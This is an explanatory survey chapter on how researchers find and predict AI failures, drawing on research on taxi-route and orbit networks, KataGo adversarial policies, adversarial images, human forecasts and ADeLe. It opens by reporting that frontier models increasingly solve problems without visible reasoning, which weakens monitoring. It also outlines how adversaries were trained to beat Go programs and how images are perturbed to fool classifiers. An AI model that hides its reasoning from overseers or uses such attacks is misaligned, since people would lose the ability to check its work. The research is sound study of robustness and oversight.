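The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and concluded that other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In this respect the most capable systems are becoming more opaque. This makes methods that read internal activity more important, but those methods still cover only a small part of what a model does.

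### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Understanding even part of how a model works can reveal a context in which it fails, and one that people can recognise. Anthropic traced why Claude sometimes invents facts about people. A circuit that is on by default makes the model decline to answer. When a question is about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for familiar names switches the circuit off and the model answers. When researchers asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, the model declined. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, it quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

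The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The familiar name switches off the refusal, and the model invents a plausible answer. This suggests that the risk may be greatest for people whose names appear often in the training text with few details, rather than for the most obscure people, whose names the model would not recognise. A user could act on this without seeing the circuit, for instance by checking answers about the minor co-authors of famous papers. The trace shows that this cause exists, but not what share of invented facts it explains.

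### A network that learned Manhattan from taxi routes

Researchers can examine a failure more thoroughly when they know exactly what the model should have learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan without showing them a map. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. On new trips, the shortest-route network gave a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

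The researchers then tested whether the networks had worked out the street map. If two routes lead to the same corner, the same moves are possible from there, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. The shortest-route network scored 10% and the random-walk network 50%, while a perfect map would score 100%. The researchers also drew a map from the routes that the random-walk network produced, adding a street wherever a route needed one. This map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

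The weakness appeared when the researchers added detours. Each move had a 1% chance of being replaced with the legal move the network rated least likely. The shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, so roughly 1 − 0.99³⁸ = 32% of trips would include at least one detour. The fall is therefore about as large as it would be if almost every detour ruined the trip. A taxi driver who knew the city could easily recover from a single wrong turn. The random-walk network, whose training data included taxis in many unusual positions, still gave valid routes about half the time when the researchers overruled three-quarters of its moves.

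Vafa and colleagues concluded from the networks' outputs that the networks were far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the encoded position to that of a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the correct move from the new position.

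The network failed because it sometimes represented the taxi's location incorrectly. It encodes more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a layer with 1,600 dimensions, so the directions overlap, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48°. The signal for the current intersection weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Interference can then make the signal for another intersection stronger. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same possible moves tend to have similar directions, but sometimes the network picks a move that is possible at the other intersection and not at the taxi's actual location.

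Such late and distant positions made up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. Beckmann and colleagues checked their explanation by changing its supposed causes. Moving the destination further away without changing the first part of the route lowered the continuation test score from 98% to 17%. Artificially strengthening the signal for the correct intersection cut the share of trips with an impossible move from 8.5% to 2.7%.

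Inspection showed that the puzzling errors occur on long trips that are still far from their destination, a context that anyone can recognise but that ordinary test routes would rarely include. It also revealed a difference between two networks that both fail under detours. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same reliability, so the original conclusion holds for that network. It needs different training routes, while the other network mainly needs to keep better track of its position.

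But the researchers already knew that the random-walk network failed and were looking for the cause. They also had a complete street map to compare with its activity. No comparable reference exists for what a general language model should know about medicine or law.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also fail at a new task that seems to need only what it already knows. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. A physicist who could do this would probably know that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the correct forces, had it predict others, and then used a program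 to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it did not depend on the distance between the two bodies. The same procedure found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

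The team found a clue to what networks learn instead when they trained one to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from a list of moves. The network often put pieces in the wrong places, but its wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. It had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest. It therefore treated some positions as alike that a player would keep apart, which causes no problems until someone asks where the pieces are.

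The orbit experiment examined the network's outputs, not its internal activity. As the taxi case shows, strange outputs do not prove that a network lacks an accurate internal representation. But it would have been wrong to infer from the network's perfect orbits that it could also calculate forces.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People might be able to learn an AI system's unfamiliar concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for directions that might represent concepts, and kept those that they could teach to another AI system and that contained something absent from human games. For each concept, they selected positions that illustrated it, along with AlphaZero's moves.

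Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve such positions unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions with the same concepts, and finally attempted new positions. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. With only four players, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. Still, all four improved, so human experts can learn at least some machine concepts that are unfamiliar from human chess.

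The researchers deliberately chose concepts that were teachable, so the result is weak evidence about the ones they discarded. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason to expect that many of those are harder to teach. They studied another network that plays at grandmaster level and tried to detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its activity. Their accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones, which contribute most to the network's strength. The deeper layers may drop information that no longer affects the choice of move, or they may use concepts that chess players lack.

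People who learn a system's concepts don't necessarily learn its weaknesses. The grandmasters practised finding AlphaZero's good moves, so their results don't show whether they could have predicted its bad ones.

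## Deliberate searches for inputs that make models fail

To find out where game-playing programs like AlphaZero play badly, some researchers have trained other programs to beat them. Researchers also search for pictures that image classifiers get wrong. Inputs found through deliberate searches like these are called *adversarial inputs* if they make a model fail.

An ordinary test estimates how often a system fails on inputs like those it will receive in use. A deliberate search can prove that the system fails in some context, even one so rare that an ordinary test would almost never include it. The search doesn't show how often that context arises, because the searcher chose inputs to make the system fail. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since a better search might find one.

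A calculation shows why deliberate searches find failures that random testing misses. Suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 colour values of a small picture, giving each a weight of +1 or −1. If random noise moves every value up or down by one unit, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about √3,072, or 55 units. An attacker who knows the weights can make every one-unit change push the total in the same direction, moving it by 3,072. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

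### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs have played Go better than any person for about a decade.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program then explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it explores per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

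The researchers trained an opponent, the adversary, in three steps:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it could not learn, and gave the adversary random starting weights.
2. The two programs played each other, and the adversary learned from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. The adversary began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

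The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early, which worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and repeated the training. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour.

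The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it played at about a novice's level in more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beats KataGo by exploiting one misjudgement. It starts a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, using moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

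The team also changed single stones so that a ring was no longer complete. In one position, this hardly affected the score and didn't change which moves were best, so a Go player would treat the two boards as alike, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players used the same method to beat several other leading programs. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the attack as a method for strong amateurs and says its readers probably could not carry it out.

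As far as the researchers know, none of the many professionals who had used KataGo since its public release in 2019 had exploited this weakness. Rings of this kind are very rare in normal games. Building one takes poor moves that give KataGo a huge lead, so a player trying to play well would have had little reason to try it. KataGo's practice against itself did not expose the problem either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that playing only against an identical opponent may discourage a program from exploring unusual strategies.

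The 97.3% win rate therefore applies only to opponents who aim for the weakness. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games may never see it misjudge a ring.

### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the retrained program, the adversary won 47% of games when the program used 4,096 visits.

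Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In the first, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings. Attackers that had trained against these programs still beat them with rings:

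| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences removed the weakness, and the vision transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolution caused it. The rows are not a fair ranking of the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs used different amounts of search.

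The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and all the rings about equally easy to defend against, but the retrained programs did not generalise from the old rings to the new ones. Adding examples of a failure to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the category people see in those examples. The researchers also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

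Retraining did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so searches that need less computing would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't have to train an opponent before it can find situations that game-playing programs handle badly.

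These searches also made KataGo's failures easier to predict. Anyone who knows about the rings can now name a context in which the tested versions are likely to fail, which nobody had done before the search. The searches can't provide a complete list of such contexts, and each new attack on a retrained program exposed a weakness that the previous ones had missed.

### Features that people cannot see

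To attack an image classifier, someone usually starts with a photograph that it classifies correctly. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the directions that make a wrong answer more likely. After several rounds, the classifier may label a dog as a plane, even though people still see the same dog.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the attacks exploit patterns that help to classify pictures but that people can't see. Many researchers had regarded these errors as accidents of training that better models would avoid. The paper defines a feature f as any number calculated from a picture x. With two classes, y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. The feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that it tends to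 point to the right class. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to every picture.

Suppose two features both average +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A small change to the pixels can shift the first feature by at most 0.1, so it still indicates the right animal after an attack. A change of the same size can shift the second by 3, which lets an attacker make it indicate the wrong one. The second feature is useful but *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features.

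The main experiment tested whether non-robust features were enough to classify ordinary pictures:

1. The team trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They altered each training picture very slightly so that this network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled the picture with that class. A cat might look unchanged to people but now have the label "deer".
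3. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures, whose labels looked wrong to people.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network was right on 63.3% of the ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a stricter version, the researchers gave each class a fixed new label, so they labeled all the cats "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals would call an ordinary cat a deer, but the new network was still right 43.7% of the time. On a larger set of more detailed photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

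The team also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that a network hardened against attacks used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was much harder to fool.

These results are some of the strongest evidence that networks can sort images by real patterns that people don't use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't grasp features spread across a whole picture. Opacity is also harder to overcome when a network relies on such patterns, because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, an explanation in terms of ears and tails can't accurately describe how it decides.

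### Rival explanations

Some of the accuracy in the first version came from visible features. An attack on a picture of a cat may add faint traces of a deer that a new network can learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a simple classifier limited to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled pictures. With the fixed labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result is much more reliable.

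Another critic showed that some adversarial inputs exploit accidental errors in a network rather than useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fooled one network while avoiding changes that would fool others. It succeeded 98.6% of the time against its target and 0.8% of the time against a newly trained network, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for a standard attack. A new network trained on Nakkiran's inputs learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that it had never claimed that all adversarial inputs come from useful features, but had argued that removing accidental errors would not prevent every attack, because some useful features could still be exploited.

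How useful non-robust features are may also depend on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built pictures that contained only non-robust features and used them to train networks in several ways. On one data set, a network trained to predict labels kept about 65% of the accuracy it would have had with natural pictures, while one trained to remove noise kept only 14%. With robust features, both kept more than 85%. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for a particular kind of training than real properties of the objects.

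A newer explanation is superposition, the same overlap of features that led the taxi network to confuse one intersection with another. An attacker could slightly activate many unrelated features, so that their combined interference resembles a strong signal for the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this on very small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. The evidence is less direct for a full-sized image classifier, because nobody knows how to change its superposition without changing anything else. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no explanation of adversarial inputs is widely accepted yet.

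Each of these accounts can be right about some inputs, but they have different implications for prediction. If the cause is a useful pattern in the data, independently trained networks will tend to share the weakness, so an attack on one may work on another. If the cause is an accident of one training run, retraining the network may remove the weakness but may also introduce a different one.

### Images that only the network treats as alike

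Adversarial inputs are pictures that look the same to people but that a network responds to differently. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for the reverse, images and sounds that differ from natural ones but produce nearly the same activity at some stage of a network. These are called *model metamers*. The name comes from the study of colour vision, where *metamers* are physically different lights that look identical to people.

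To make one, the researchers recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage while it processed a natural image. They then started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. The later stages depend only on that activity, so the network gave both images the same label.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognise those made from a network's early stages, but their accuracy fell to near chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks tested, and people's accuracy fell similarly with two networks that recognise spoken words. Changes to the networks' design or training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

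People had more trouble with metamers that other networks also failed to recognise. Much of what a network treats as equivalent therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than required by the task. Some changes to a network made its metamers more recognisable without making it more robust to attack, so metamers measure something different from vulnerability to attack.

The experiment shows that a network can confidently label an image that looks like meaningless static to a person. It doesn't show that the network will mislabel real photographs, because a camera is extremely unlikely to produce such an image. Also, nobody trained the networks to distinguish noise from objects. The result matters more for people who rely on low confidence to warn them of unfamiliar inputs, since high confidence doesn't guarantee that an input resembles anything in the training data.

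### Whether designed images also fool people

People have visual illusions too, so these failures may not be unique to machines. Researchers can use a network's weights to calculate which changes will mislead it, but they can't do this with a brain. If they could, they might find equally strange images that fool people.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether images designed to fool networks also affect people. In the first experiment, the researchers altered pictures so that networks would choose the wrong label. They also applied the same alterations upside down, which preserved the amount of noise but removed most of its effect on networks. 38 people saw each picture briefly, followed by a distracting pattern, and chose between two labels, such as "dog" and "cat". Their error rate was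 roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the alterations were the right way up. But these alterations were fairly large, and may have hidden important parts of the pictures.

Three more experiments, with nearly 400 people each, used smaller alterations and no time limit. Participants compared two versions of the same picture and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. They favoured the version that networks rated as more cat-like, with a bias of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. The bias grew with the size of the alteration.

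People are therefore sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but much less so. An attack can completely change a network's answer, whereas these participants showed a slight preference when the picture itself gave them no reason to choose either version. A person who looks at an altered picture of a dog will normally see a dog and have no reason to expect the network to classify it as anything else.

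People may do better when asked to guess the machine's answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate how a network would label images designed to fool it, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how well people can do this. In its experiments, agreement between people and the network depended heavily on the choice of images and the labels offered, and fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for such factors. Some people had apparently made educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour.

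### Current models

None of these image experiments tested the multimodal models of 2026, and many used networks that are now old. The closest evidence on current models comes from Humanity's First Exam, which also searched for failures, but by hand and with ordinary-looking questions. The best models now answer nearly all of its prompts correctly on a single try.

Those scores don't measure how the models would perform against a search aimed at them, because the writers chose their prompts using earlier models, not an algorithm that could adjust thousands of pixels at once. The retrained KataGo also did very well against the adversary that had beaten its predecessor, until the researchers trained the adversary again.

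## Who can predict a model's failures: people and trained predictors

A deliberate search can show that a model has a weakness, but someone about to rely on an answer needs to know whether the model is likely to get that question wrong. Researchers have tested how well people, and programs trained for the purpose, can predict this. Most of the tests with people used language models from 2020 to 2023, which were much weaker than today's, so the results are better evidence of how people tend to judge models than of how often current models fail.

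### Difficulty as a guide to errors

An obvious way to predict where a model will fail is to judge how hard each question looks. This works if difficulty concordance is high, meaning that the model errs more often on questions people find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured difficulty concordance in 32 models from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (an open scientific project) families. Some were trained only to continue text, while others were trained further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers.

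The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and reorganised information such as a conference timetable. To put these tasks on one scale, the researchers asked people how likely an average person was to fail at various items. For most tasks, they chose a simple feature that matched those estimates, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carries in a sum. On the resulting scale from 0 to 100, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, meaning that people expect about 35% of people to get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling the 16 letters of "acknowledgements" scores 97.

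Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for almost every task and family of models. Someone who knows nothing else about a model can therefore reasonably guess that it is more likely to get the harder of two questions wrong. But the models also failed on some of the easiest items. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. The one exception was a range of easy science questions, on which GPT-4 was almost perfect.

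These findings are compatible. If a model gets 90% of easy items right, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones, difficulty predicts its errors well. But a user who can tolerate only one error in 100 could not rely on the model at any level of difficulty. The model has no *operating range* for her purpose, that is, no set of conditions in which someone has shown it to be reliable enough.

A more capable model can also surprise its users more. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so people didn't use them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people a reason to trust them with arithmetic, but they failed at requests like "Add 3913 and 92". The same model might succeed if the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead.

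Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model avoided a question, either by declining or by producing text that was not an answer. Avoidance is useful because the user can see that the model can't help. It became much rarer with further training and had almost disappeared in GPT-4, and plausible wrong answers replaced much of it. Models also didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

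In a second study, participants judged whether models' outputs were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were difficult. These mistakes were rare only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check by comparing the letters.

Most of the participants were not experts, and the researchers left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, as many current systems do. Models now make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, as the best scores in Humanity's First Exam showed. But the models' weakest skills there were often the ones people find easiest, so how hard people find a question may have become a worse guide to the errors that remain.

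### How people generalise from one answer

Users also learn from the answers they have already seen, and use them to predict how a model will answer new questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this with a *human generalisation function*, b(x | x′, f), which is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly after she has seen its answer to question x′.

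The researchers collected 18,972 examples in an online survey, using questions from 79 tasks in fields such as law, mathematics and logic. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When people did change their estimate, they followed patterns that a program could learn. Given one case in which people had changed their estimate and one in which they had not, the best program identified the case with the change 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the model had answered the other question correctly did so 60% of the time. People were more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than after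 seeing a right one.

The patterns often misled participants. In one question, three friends in a football team swapped positions, and Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly worked out who ended up where. Participants who saw this became more confident that the model would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong. The same inference would usually be sound for a person, because people's knowledge and skills are nested.

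When people generalise like this, a more capable model can give them more wrong answers than a less capable one. Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so she asks it nothing else and gets no wrong answers. She sees the second solve a multivariable problem and decides that it can do any mathematics. She then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and it gets a third of them wrong.

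Vafa and colleagues then tested whether this happens with real models. They used their program to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer from each of eight models. They calculated a score that is higher when people are confident about answers that turn out right and doubtful about answers that turn out wrong. The weight on wrong answers depends on how sure a user has to be before she relies on the model.

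For a user who needs to be only 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones. GPT-4 then came last with 0.379, below Alpaca's 0.392.

The researchers concluded that larger models can induce false confidence. However, the reversal is small and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. The scores imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, and about as confident in Alpaca's. The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes a model makes, and GPT-4 made fewer. The experiment is good evidence that seeing one answer gives people a poor idea of where any of these models will fail, but much weaker evidence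 that people who switch to a stronger model end up with more errors.

Participants saw only one answer, so someone who has used a model for months may generalise better than they did. The researchers also expect people's habits to change as they get to know these systems, and recommend repeating the survey over time.

### Forecasting GPT-4

People might do better if they could think about each question for as long as they liked. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players read 28 questions and give the probability that GPT-4 will answer each one correctly. The game scores forecasts by *log loss*, −ln(p), where p is the probability the player gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a player who always answers 50% gets 0.69.

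The average player did worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions, according to Carlini's results page. The two exceptions were naming the capital of France and a calculus problem. The average loss over all the questions was about 1.40, twice what players would have got by always answering 50%.

This result could come from players who had some idea of what GPT-4 could do but were much too sure of it, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A player who is 99% sure of every forecast and right 70% of the time has a loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61, or about 1.39. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting models' errors, describes people in the game as only marginally better than random guessing.

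The questions probably make people look worse at predicting models than they are in everyday use. Carlini invites visitors to suggest questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so the answers are hard to predict by design. The players were also whoever visited the website. Carlini warns that the game dates from August 2023 and that current models probably behave very differently.

### The jagged frontier

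*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment from the same year, tested what happens when professionals use a model on a task it can't do well. In the experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on realistic assignments with or without GPT-4. The *jagged frontier* is the uneven boundary between tasks on which AI helps people and tasks on which it makes their work worse. Two tasks that look equally hard to a professional may lie on different sides of it.

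About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks inside the frontier, such as thinking up a new product and writing persuasively about it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

The others had to use figures and interviews to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be outside the frontier. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84% got the right answer, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the overview did not bring consultants up to the accuracy of those who worked without AI.

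The consultants who used GPT-4 were wrong more often than those who worked alone, but their answers were rated more coherent. The average coherence score was 5.9 for consultants working alone, 6.9 for those with GPT-4, and 7.3 for those with GPT-4 and the overview. A manager who judged the reports by how well they read would therefore have preferred the less accurate group.

Many of the consultants did not recognise that the model was misleading them, even though they were experts in this kind of work and the task was familiar. But nobody asked them to forecast where GPT-4 would fail, so the experiment measures their reliance on the model rather than their ability to predict its failures. The researchers also picked the task for its difficulty, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. The boundary between what models can and can't do has moved a long way since 2023,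 and a consultant who learned it then would have had to relearn it several times.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation of how a model works helps people predict its errors only if they draw the right conclusion from it. Someone who learns that the cow classifier relied on grass still has to realise that it will fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people see the problem when an AI system relies on an irrelevant cue. Their 59 participants evaluated a simulated AI system that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. To explain each decision, the screen showed five other pictures that supposedly activated the system in a similar way. The system had used whatever all five pictures had in common.

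The researchers varied the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they were facing and what they were doing, all of which affect the danger. They also varied the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. If all five pictures had the same background, the system was relying on it and might fail somewhere else. An instructional video had warned participants that if the pictures were too similar, they should doubt whether the system would recognise other scenes.

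Participants rated the system on a scale from 0 to 100. When the distance stayed the same in all five pictures, the average rating was 60.1, compared with 48.5 when it varied. Keeping the direction or the action the same also raised ratings, but by less. The average was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 59 participants, 40 gave much the same ratings either way, 14 preferred the system that kept the background, and 5 preferred the one that ignored it.

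Most participants evidently did not treat reliance on the background as a fault. But they rated how well the system had done its job and did not predict how it would perform on new pictures. Someone could rate a correct decision highly and still expect the system to fail at a different station. In a direct test, participants would have predicted which new scenes the system would get wrong.

Müller and Klausing cite several other experiments in which similar explanations did help people notice that a model relied on something irrelevant. Those explanations usually isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on a medical scan, so people could see the problem in one small part of the picture. With the railway pictures, participants had to notice that something recurred across five whole scenes and then decide that it shouldn't.

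Explanations that a model writes about its own answers may be even less useful. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues gave people explanations that a language model had written to support a statement. People could not reliably judge from the explanations whether the statement was correct, even when the model's internal probabilities were a good guide.

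Explanations are most likely to help when they name a single cue people already have a concept for, much as participants in the experiment with ranked political posts could predict an algorithm that used a familiar concept. Even then, people may need someone to explain what follows from the cue.

### Predicting failure from what a question demands

A program that predicts a model's failures can learn from thousands of the model's past answers, more than any user could remember. Researchers usually call such a program an "assessor".

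The simplest way to forecast whether a model will answer a question correctly is to use its average score, but this gives the same forecast for every question. DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that score doesn't show which problems it got wrong.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", that makes a separate forecast for each question. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The method has four steps:

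1. The researchers wrote 18 scales that describe what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.
2. A language model used the scales to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers compared samples of its scores with people's to check that they agreed.
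3. They ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each one's ability on every scale. An ability of 3 means that the model succeeds half the time on questions at level 3, as long as the question's other demands are no higher. The 18 numbers make up the model's *ability profile*.
4. For each model, they trained a failure predictor on the questions' demand scores and a record of which ones the model had answered correctly. They also gave it a measure of how easy it was to guess the answer, as in a multiple-choice question.

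People can roughly predict and explain a model's failures from the profile alone. For example, a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in knowledge of social science will probably fail on a question that needs level 1 reasoning and level 4 knowledge of social science, because it lacks the knowledge. The trained predictor is more accurate because it learns how the demands combine. It is a *random forest*, which averages the results of many decision trees.

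Researchers often measure how well a predictor works by its *AUROC*. They pair a random question that the model got right with a random one that it got wrong, and the AUROC is the share of such pairs in which the predictor gave the first question a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The researchers compared ADeLe with two predictors that worked directly from the text of the question, a language model further trained for the purpose and a predictor that used average word meanings.

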